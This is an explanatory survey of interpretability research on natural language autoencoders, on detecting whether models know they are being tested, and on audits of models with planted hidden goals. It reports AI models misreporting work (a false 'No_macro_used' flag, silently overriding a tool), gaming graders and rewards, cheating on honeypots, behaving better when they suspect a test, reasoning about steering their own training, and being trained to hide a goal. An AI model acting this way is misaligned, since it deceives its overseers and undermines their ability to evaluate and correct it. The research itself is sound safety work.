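An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features that a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation at the last token before the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

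Reinforcement learning then repeats four steps:

1. Collect a batch of activations from the target model.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of them.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and give the verbalizer a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², so that smaller errors earn more.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make high-reward descriptions more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

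Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor turns the description "a calendar calculation" into (0.8, 0.6), a squared error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. It turns "a poem about spring" into (0, 1), a squared error of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Training makes the first description more likely. If the average squared error were 0.08 and the average squared distance from the mean activation were 0.32, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would be 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75.

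Another penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. By the end of training, the NLAs in the study had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions had also become more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For example, a grader's accuracy in classifying texts from the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

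### Three cases in Claude models

The first case comes from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number, so a user would naturally assume that the tool had confirmed the answer.

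According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and later returned to that result. Descriptions that mentioned deception or something incorrect appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and when the model answered, it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's. This is good evidence for where the 491 came from, but the graph doesn't test the references to deception. The absence of those references at earlier tokens is evidence against a plan only if the verbalizer would have described one.

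In the second case, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA described the model as reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's own text mentioned neither a grader nor an attempt to mislead one.

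Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no independent check of this description. The script itself shows that the model broke the rule and wrote that it had followed it. That false statement was presumably meant for some reader, but the script doesn't show whether the reader was a grader or a user, or whether the model had simply learned to state that it had followed its instructions. Only the NLA's description points to a grader, and that detail matters most for distinguishing a proxy goal from carelessness.

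The researchers then studied grader awareness in a simpler setting where they could intervene, using Opus 4.6 and the odd-number test on which the Jacobian lens's word lists had been too vague. The model always gave an odd number, as the user asked, when the system prompt didn't include the formula rewarding even numbers. When the prompt included the formula, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had registered the reward, suspected an alignment test, and was weighing odd and even answers.

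To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and replaced "reward" with "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

Δ = reconstructor(edited description) − reconstructor(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

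The number α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers averaged the difference over five descriptions and applied it only at that one token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had less effect. All of its answers were still numbers, so the steering hadn't simply made its output incoherent.

This is the strongest check of the three, because the edit changed only the part of the description about the reward, yet it affected which number the model chose. It supports the claim that the model represented the reward and acted on it. It doesn't test whether the model suspected an alignment test, since the researchers left that part of the description unedited. A random vector is also a fairly weak control, since adding the idea of a penalty might change the model's answers in some more general way. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and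 on details of how the researchers ran the model, and it did not appear when they used Anthropic's public interface.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and looking for independent confirmation before trusting them.

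Themes are more reliable than specifics. For example, an NLA correctly reported that a text was about Korean historical records but wrongly said that it named a particular source. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, give the overall figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA:

| What the claim is about | Share of claims that fit the text |
|---|---|
| A theme | 64% |
| A named person, place or other entity | 28% |
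| A specific detail | 24% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims one at a time increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

All of these tests concern statements about the text, which a reader can check. Nobody knows whether statements about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern. An auditor might reasonably give more weight to a grader mentioned at many tokens than to one mentioned only once, but repetition wouldn't rule out a consistent mistake.

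The error rate stayed roughly flat during training for the Claude models, but it rose for smaller open ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to compare the descriptions with the source text. They also developed a version called Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor models the whole range of activations that could fit a description instead of producing a single estimate. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

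| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Some of these claims may still be true of the model, since an activation can represent things that the text doesn't state. The descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. A language model given only a description from one of Anthropic's released NLAs could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

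False claims survive because the training rewards reconstruction, whether or not the claims are true. Zhang and Turner showed this by warm-starting an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

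One likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true statements. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the last token matters far more for reconstruction than the others. Reinforcement learning removes material that is useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, it disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so reinforcement learning won't necessarily remove it.

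*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested the claims in a released Qwen NLA's descriptions by replacing them one at a time with false ones. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Still, a high reconstruction score is evidently not strong evidence that any particular sentence is true.

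Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims in the descriptions and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing it only for the last 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness.

### The choice of layer

An NLA normally describes activations from a single layer, so it can miss information that is easier to find in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in the model organism that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models and their biases. Those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who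 used only the later layer would have missed what connected them.

The choice of layer may also explain why steering with edited descriptions is unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot-and-rabbit rhyme experiment on Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered with the difference. This worked only about half the time and sometimes gave odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description changed nothing. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. The failures on Opus 4.6 therefore weaken the support for the description but don't show that it was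 wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA for Qwen3 8B the activations from 28 layers at once. It was better than the ordinary NLA at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected at an early layer, and at naming secret words that were easier to find there. It did about as well or better on their other tests. Every score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but some later declined even though reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method when Qwen was solving a maths problem.

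### Report or inference?

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, people at a party may know who "the man with the champagne" is even if his glass contains water. An NLA's description could be wrong in this way if the verbalizer and the reconstructor use words as a private code, or if the verbalizer adds conclusions that the activation doesn't contain.

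Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by changing the form of the descriptions while keeping their meaning. They shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing their contradictions lowered the FVE more, but these changes also removed information. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of a code, though they had seen signs of the problem in early experiments without a warm start, when some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

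These tests would miss a code made of ordinary but false statements, because such statements remain after translation into French. Dingeto found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories whose facts he controlled. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true statements kept their effect. No one has shown that this happens in NLAs for large models, but an independently trained reconstructor would usefully supplement the French translation.

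Conclusions that the verbalizer adds are harder to test for. The verbalizer is a full copy of a capable model, so if an activation in Mythos Preview encoded only a rule against macros and a false statement about following it, the verbalizer could have inferred that a grader might be involved and written this down as the model's own thought. This wouldn't necessarily make the reconstruction worse. The warm start may encourage such additions, since it trains the verbalizer on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for these guesses "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

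The researchers accept that the verbalizer could draw its own inferences, and call this the most worrying possibility. They argue that it has little to reason from, because it receives only a single activation, whereas a model answering a follow-up question about its behaviour can search the whole conversation for clues. It also gets no question that hints at an answer. For example, when Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied to an English message in Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply, although nobody had asked about languages. The descriptions also generally agreed with SAE features, but those features are often too broad to confirm a specific claim. The researchers present their argument as speculation. It makes elaborate inferences less likely, but a single activation can contain a good deal of information about the preceding text.

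Bazzani and Mossing provide some evidence that the descriptions do more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3 8B to judge a blog author's age, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. If the verbalizer had only recovered the text and reasoned about it as Qwen normally would, the descriptions should not have given Qwen this advantage.

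In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a broken lookup tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". A language model grading the descriptions flagged only about 1% of those from honest transcripts. This supports the idea that NLAs can detect when a model represents its own output as made up. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 and the rigged tool suggested something similar.

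The results are less encouraging for claims about why a model did something. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, or whether Qwen would have got the question wrong anyway. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which NLAs and several other methods that use activations predicted whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour no better than the transcript alone did. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. To establish that Mythos Preview set its false variable for a grader, an auditor would need to know whether it would still have done so without expecting to be graded, and a description of its activations may not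 show that.

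## Detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested

Developers test models before release to learn how they will behave afterwards. If a model recognises the tests and behaves differently during them than in ordinary use, good results are weak evidence about its goals. Suppose the coding model follows the task description when it expects someone to examine its work, and otherwise writes whatever passes the tests. If it recognised an audit, the results would wrongly suggest that it pursues the intended goal.

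How misleading a test is depends on how often the model recognises it and on how much this changes what the model does. Suppose the model recognises a share q of its test runs. It misbehaves at a rate mₐ in the runs it recognises and at a rate mᵤ in the others, so the testers see:

observed rate = q · mₐ + (1 − q) · mᵤ

Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of test runs and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs. In real use, where the model doesn't suspect a test, the rate would be 10%, or 20 times as high. If the model misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it suspects a test, its suspicion doesn't distort the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this "evaluation invariance". Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for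 Claude, which say that Claude may mention that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences may be real.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions in artificial scenarios when it read them as puzzles or hacking contests. In one case, its written reasoning treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution. Similarly, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) warn in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake.

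Policymakers also rely on such tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, lists three countermeasures to a model's awareness of being tested: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the awareness itself.

### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025. It called the model its "most aligned" yet, but the model was unusually good at noticing tests. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. The system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model, was the company's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability.

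The researchers looked for internal representations that had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety". The features were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. This suggests that the model represented something artificial about the scenario, whether or not it mentioned a test.

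When the researchers then suppressed the features by steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Gurnee and colleagues later got a similar result on the same model with the Jacobian lens. Both experiments are causal evidence that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on these representations.

It is less clear that the representations amount to a belief about being tested. Pushing a model's activations hard enough in almost any direction can disrupt its behaviour, so researchers compare the result with the effect of equally strong control vectors unrelated to tests. If the controls increase misbehaviour just as much, the cause is probably general damage. Even if they increase it clearly less, the representations may also respond to other fake or suspicious things, such as phishing emails. Suppressing them could then make the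 model less careful in general, and some of the added misbehaviour could come from losing caution that the model would also have had in real use.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for the model's better results. Its behaviour also improved in some tests where it lacked the context to tell the test from an identical situation in real use. This is a good argument about Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in general, but it is weaker for extreme scenarios such as blackmail, because users rarely put a model in such a situation and the scenario itself may reveal the test.

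Because of this problem, Anthropic withheld test results for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests consisted of many variants of three scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. According to a passage of the system card that Simon Willison quotes, Haiku 4.5 often said in all three that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore expected the model to be aware of the test also in runs where it did not say so, and did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

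Removing statements about being tested from the training data does not seem to remove a model's awareness of being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher who had worked on training models not to scheme described filtering out every training transcript that mentioned an evaluation. Such mentions still became more common during the short training run that followed. The same happened with Claude Opus 4.5, which ended up with about as much evaluation awareness as Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had trained it differently. The speaker expects evaluation awareness to emerge by default in models trained with reinforcement learning.

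### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, to look for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. In one version of the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

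To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers randomly picked 50 tokens from the model's responses in each one, excluding tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, and a language model judged whether each description showed awareness of a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

The judging was difficult because many test questions look like exam questions, and a description can mention an exam without implying that anyone is testing the model. These are some of the phrases that the grader had to separate:

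| Test | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | "this is a safety evaluation context" | "AI assistant reasoning through tool availability" |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench) | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" | "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" |

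Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader applied their criteria well, but not that the criteria identify what the tested model believed. A model could recognise the format of MMLU, a well-known benchmark, without thinking "I am being tested".

The researchers applied the measure to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For comparison, they used transcripts of Anthropic employees working with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. They also included conversations Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, which resemble alignment tests more than ordinary use does.

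In the Claude Code transcripts, the method found awareness of being tested in 2 of 50 (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a rough estimate of how often the method finds awareness in ordinary use, and looked for tests where the rate exceeded 5%. It did in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate of written mentions exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

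The 5% line is only a rough cutoff, because 2 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. A test with a rate slightly above it may not differ from ordinary use. The stronger result is that the NLA detected awareness on several tests where nobody could have found it by reading the transcripts.

On the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model's own text expressed it. This is partly due to sampling, because the remark about a test took up only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If a remark takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 22% chance of including any of it. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark did not express awareness, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. The verbalizer therefore seems able to miss a thought while the model is writing it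 down. The researchers leave the reason to future work.

### Checking a measure of belief without seeing the belief

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the NLA's descriptions can't be compared with a known correct answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected. One such check compared tests with real traffic.

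In another experiment, they steered the model. They took the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement, and added this vector at every layer. The vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle of the model, a size that had generally kept the model coherent in an earlier audit. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. This held even for multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, where the model never mentioned a test in writing.

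They also reanalysed transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic ran nine alignment tests while steering the model, at several strengths, away from awareness of being tested. On six of the tests, the NLA measure and written mentions of being tested were both near zero even without steering. On the other three, both fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

For the last check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four candidates it was. On every test, the measure was the same or lower after the rewrite, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

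All three checks came out as predicted, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were unrelated to the model's state, but each result also has a simpler explanation. The researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one whose activations the verbalizer described, so the descriptions may just reflect the vector. The other two checks changed the text, and the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6 that can recognise a famous benchmark. For SWE-bench, it sometimes gave the name. Even if an activation contains enough information to identify a benchmark, the model may not have drawn that conclusion while answering. The checks rule out pure invention but not this kind of inference by the verbalizer, so they are stronger evidence that the activations contain recognisable signs of a test than that the model believes it is being tested.

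### Why the percentages are not probabilities

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. A result of 20% does not mean that Opus 4.6 believes it is in a test 20% of the time, or that it is 20% confident. The number depends on arbitrary choices, above all on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each token independently has a chance p of producing a description that counts, the chance that a transcript counts as aware is:

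P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of sampled tokens. If p is 1%, sampling 10 tokens would mark about 10% of transcripts as aware, sampling 50 would mark 39%, and sampling 200 would mark 87%, with no change to the model.

Comparing responses to the original and rewritten prompts within one test is relatively safe, because the responses will usually be of similar length and the errors should largely cancel out. Comparing a short answer to a science question with a long response in the blackmail scenario is riskier, because 50 tokens cover a much larger share of the short answer.

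### Asking the model, or training a probe

An easier way to measure awareness is to show the model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. But the model can then search the whole text and connect clues for the first time, so a correct answer may not show what it thought while it was working. In the coding example, the model might have written its calendar program without considering who would read it, and only concluded that the faulty April test looked planted once it was asked about the transcript.

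The model would also have to answer honestly, which is in doubt if it might be deceiving its developers. Even an honest answer might not match what the model does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Claude Mythos 5 often attacked targets in simulated tasks even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

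An NLA has less context to draw inferences from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest it may also report honestly where the model would not, because training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully. A linear probe might also detect unspoken awareness, and they don't claim that only an NLA can.

Abdelnabi and Salem used probes in 2025 to detect whether models thought they were being tested. They found directions in reasoning models' activations related to test awareness, and steered the models along them to see how compliance with harmful requests changed. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every token, so it would not miss a short remark by sampling only some of them. Its score also doesn't depend on a verbalizer's choice of words.

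Training a probe for this is hard because researchers know which transcripts came from tests, but not in which ones the model noticed it was being tested. If they train the probe to separate tests from real traffic, it may only detect features common in tests, such as lettered options or unusually tidy emails. If they train it on prompts that do or don't announce a test, it may detect any discussion of testing, just as the first probe in the earlier two-number example detected any discussion of cheating. The NLA seems to have made a similar mistake with the conversations about designing evaluations.

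Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A probe and an NLA could both respond to the format of a benchmark, in which case they would agree even though neither had measured the model's belief. A developer who wants to know how far to trust test results learns more by changing the model's apparent belief and measuring how its behaviour changes. This also measures the second quantity in the formula at the start.

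### Findings on newer Claude models

Anthropic has since made internal measurements of awareness a regular part of its system cards. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported separately on measuring unspoken awareness, on inhibiting it, and on unspoken reasoning about graders in training. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card, gives a figure of about 29% for the share of transcripts from the main behavioural tests in which internal evidence suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested. The summary also breaks the results down by turn of the conversation:

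| Evidence of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
| Internal evidence only | 6.5% |
| Written mention only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading the text alone would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, so the internal method added many cases. But the method gave clear evidence in only about a quarter of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. This weakness, which also appeared on the blackmail test, suggests that the method misses some unspoken cases too. According to the summary, Anthropic considered the overall rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably full understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

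By June 2026, the signs of awareness were stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described both awareness of tests and reasoning about grading as significant and not always written out. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had been modest so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its safety case.

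The most recent models with published figures are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. For the system card, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence that the model was aware of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema quotes 43% of transcripts at this level for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because that measure didn't require a connection to a choice.

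cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. That is a serious gap. A model that refused to blackmail someone because it suspected a test could score 6 or more, but so could a model that went ahead because it took the scenario for a puzzle. The score also rests on a judge's interpretation of the readings, whereas the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 changed the representations and measured the result.

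An outside experiment gives preliminary evidence that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task that gives the model a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

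Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have flaws, and peralice concluded that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, Fable 5.2 cheated less on the honeypots because it recognised them, not because it was more honest.

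The evidence is still limited. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the honeypot and the added line because they had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. The line also tells the model that its conduct matters here, so it may work partly as a warning. Still, the experiment measures what the system card does not cover, and it can be run without access to the model's internals.

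A model may be aware of how it is being trained, as well as of being tested. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, cites a passage in the Mythos 5.2 system card where the model reasons in detail about how GRPO reinforces different behaviours. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions might affect its future behaviour through training. A model that reasons this way could choose answers to influence how training changes it, and its good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of its goals.

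Cam proposes removing descriptions of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods from the pre-training data of potentially dangerous models. The arguments for this are mostly conceptual so far. Removing the descriptions would make a known benchmark harder to recognise, but it would help less with scenarios like the one with Kyle, which a model can find suspicious without having read about them.

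## Audits of models with planted hidden goals

Nobody knows for certain what goal a released model such as Mythos 5.2 is pursuing, so nobody can check whether an interpretability method has identified it correctly. Researchers can get around this by training a model to pursue a goal they keep secret, then having other people or AI agents try to work out what it is.

### A model that tries to please its grader

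Anthropic announced the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025. The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a proxy goal much like the coding model's. It aimed to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers in training, rather than to give good answers.

To plant this goal, Anthropic's researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that presented these errors as real findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five.

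The five held-out errors test whether the model learned a goal or only a list of habits. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Such verses are connected with chocolate omelettes only by the documents' claim that reward models rate both highly, so 47 separate habits would not lead a model to write them. The trained model exploited the held-out errors, and also new ones that the researchers described to it during testing. This is good evidence of a general aim to score well with reward models. It is harder to rule out that the model was imitating the AI systems in the documents, because that would produce much the same behavior.

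At first the model readily disclosed its goal of getting high scores. The researchers therefore trained it never to give its reasons. Part of this training taught it that reward models penalise such disclosures, so hiding the goal also helped achieve it.

### Four teams and a small set of documents

Anthropic gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its training. Three of them could also search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To answer correctly, a team had to state that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

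The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Chatting with the model had revealed many oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, which the model said added depth of flavour. It also rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with text written as private planning notes, it sometimes revealed that it was deliberately avoiding any mention of reward models. But teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

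The best-performing team found these documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about errors in reward models. The SAE appeared to have extracted information that the model had learned and was concealing.

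Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, retrieved the same documents equally well when given the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the SAE might have just been matching them by topic.

The omelette recipe, to which the model added chocolate, gave a different result. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette brings up only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching them on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. Nothing in a request for an omelette refers to a grader, so the role of these features is much stronger evidence of the model's aim. However, the researchers already knew the hidden goal when they ran this test,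 and a blind auditor would have had to pick out those features among many about cooking.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' audits of a single model. A real model's training data may contain no documents that describe what is wrong with it. If the model develops a proxy goal during reinforcement learning, auditors who search the training data may find only a large number of tasks and scores.

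### Where the goal appears inside the model

Anthropic researchers later used attribution graphs to look for the goal in the model's computation. They found a feature that, in ordinary documents, was active almost only in passages about the reward model's errors and the invented University of Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them. The feature was also active in all 100 short conversations between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when the researchers removed the conversational format and left just the user's words. The model's representation of the assistant apparently included the reward model's errors. This fits the Jacobian lens readings of "reward" and "bias" that other researchers found at the start of the same model's answers.

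The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones. In one test, where the model had just finished a poem, this lowered the probability that it would add a verse about the poem from about 48% to about 12%. Adding such a verse was one of the held-out errors, so the result connects an internal representation of the aim to behaviour that the researchers had never trained.

When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, by contrast, the features for reward-model errors contributed only weakly to the answer "chocolate". Features about cooking contributed more strongly, through direct paths. Training had evidently also created a simple habit of mentioning chocolate, although suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The same model could thus act on a represented goal in one answer and mostly on habit in another, so an auditor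 who traced only the soup answer might have missed the goal.

The original model was not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the preferred one. An automated interrogator then tried to make the model confess, and the researchers trained the model to resist it.

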